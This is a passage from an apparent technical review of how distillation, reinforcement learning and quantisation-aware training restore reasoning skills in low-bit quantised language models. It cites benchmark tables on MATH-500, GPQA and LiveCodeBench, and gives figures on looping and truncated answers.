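Reinforcement learning could not improve a model that hardly ever produced a correct answer to reward. It helped once distillation had restored enough of the model's ability. In this case, GPTQ accounted for most of the recovery, and training added 6 points.

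### Narrow training data and lost skills

Narrow data are a smaller problem for distillation when the quantised model still works well. Xin and colleagues distilled the 7B AceReason model using only programming data, and its mathematics score recovered as well as it did with both programming and mathematics data. Even distilling on random tokens did little harm. The original model's probabilities seem to contain enough information to correct errors that affect many skills at once.

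At 2 bits, narrow data were not enough. Lv and colleagues trained three models on mathematics alone:

| Test | Qwen3-4B, 16 bits | 2-bit GPTQ | 2 bits after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 95.3 | 4.8 | 78.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, 25% by guessing) | 56.1 | 20.7 | 25.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 48.4 | 0 | 0 |

Mathematics scores largely recovered, while science scores stayed at chance and programming scores at zero. The two smaller models also scored zero on programming. At 3 bits, GPTQ had left Qwen3-4B with a programming score of 20.8 per cent, and training on the same mathematical data raised it to 38.1 per cent. Training on one subject therefore seems able to improve a damaged skill in another only if some of that skill remains.

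Further training can also destroy skills without quantisation. *Max-Window Scale Estimation for Near-Lossless HiF8 W8A8 Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) describes an unquantised 1-billion-parameter model trained further on web text. Its MMLU score was 43.4 per cent with a low learning rate and 26.7 per cent, barely above guessing, with a rate ten times as high. The researchers at first compared their quantised models with the damaged 16-bit version, so the loss looked like only 2 to 3 per cent. A small gap between a trained quantised model and its baseline is evidence of little damage only if the baseline has kept its original skills.

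### Whether training repairs long answers

Short tests can greatly overstate how much a model has recovered. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distilled Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters at averages of 2.79 and 1.88 bits per weight. The models kept 86 per cent of their original scores on short questions that required no writing, 56 per cent on GSM8K, 27 per cent on MATH-500 and 16 per cent on a harder set of competition problems. From the first of these tests to the last, the original models' answers grew longer, but the problems also became harder.

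The researchers attribute much of this loss to a mismatch between training and use. Ordinary distillation shows the quantised model a fixed text and corrects its prediction at each position. In use, the model continues its own text, where one unusual token can lead to a passage unlike anything in the training data. They therefore added a second stage, in which the quantised model writes the answers itself:

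- **Fixed text:** minimise KL(original ‖ quantised) on text from a training collection
- **Own text:** minimise KL(quantised ‖ original) on answers that the quantised model has just written

The second stage also rewards correct answers and working programs. It took only a few hundred training steps. On MATH-500, the results for Qwen3-0.6B at 2.79 bits were:

| | 16 bits | After distillation | After training on its own answers |
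|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 27.2% | 10.4% | 24.2% |
| Reached the token limit | 27% | 95% | 53% |
| Ended in repetition | 12% | 70% | 17% |

This is direct evidence that training can reduce loops. The model still reached the token limit twice as often as the original, so training had not fully restored its ability to stop. Across four models and both precisions, models kept 70 per cent of their MATH-500 score with the second stage, up from 35 per cent. The second stage helped much more than the same number of extra steps of ordinary distillation on the same data.

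Some of this gain may again be new learning, because the 0.6B model ended at 43.1 per cent on GSM8K, above the original's 41.6. On MATH-500 at 2.79 bits, the 0.6B model kept 89 per cent of its original score and the 4B model kept 79 per cent, but the 0.6B model had an advantage because it learned from the original 1.7B model instead of its own original.

Chen and colleagues trained the models in a mode without long reasoning traces, and the original models' answers on MATH-500 averaged about 410 tokens. Lv and colleagues allowed up to 32,768 tokens and found that reinforcement learning made answers shorter and more accurate, but they did not report how often the models looped. There is therefore good evidence that training restores accuracy on long reasoning problems, but less evidence that it stops looping in traces of many thousands of tokens.

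### Models that their developers release in 4 bits

Some developers, such as OpenAI with gpt-oss, now include quantisation in the last stages of training so that users do not need to repair the model afterwards. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, this lets the larger gpt-oss model, with 117 billion parameters, fit on a single 80 GB chip.

Kimi trained its reasoning model K2 Thinking with the expert weights quantised to 4-bit integers, because long outputs make such models especially vulnerable to quantisation. It reports roughly twice the generation speed, and all its benchmark results are at 4 bits. LMSYS (2026) has reproduced a similar method for reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training with MXFP4 expert weights. The model writes its practice answers using the real 4-bit weights, so it learns from the same kind of text that it will produce for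 users, much as in the second stage of Chen and colleagues' method.

A good score for such a model shows that 4 bits can support strong performance, but measuring how much quantisation lowered the score would require a 16-bit version with the same training.

Developers can also train in low precision from the start, mainly to make training cheaper. This is harder because the gradients are quantised too. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) compares MXFP4 with 16-bit training for a 20-billion-parameter model of the gpt-oss design. The final loss was 3.3418 in MXFP4 and 3.3283 in 16 bits. Preventing weights from switching back and forth between grid points reduced the MXFP4 loss to 3.3350. It also reduced the extra steps that MXFP4 needed to reach a set quality from 20 per cent to 5 per cent of the 16-bit total.
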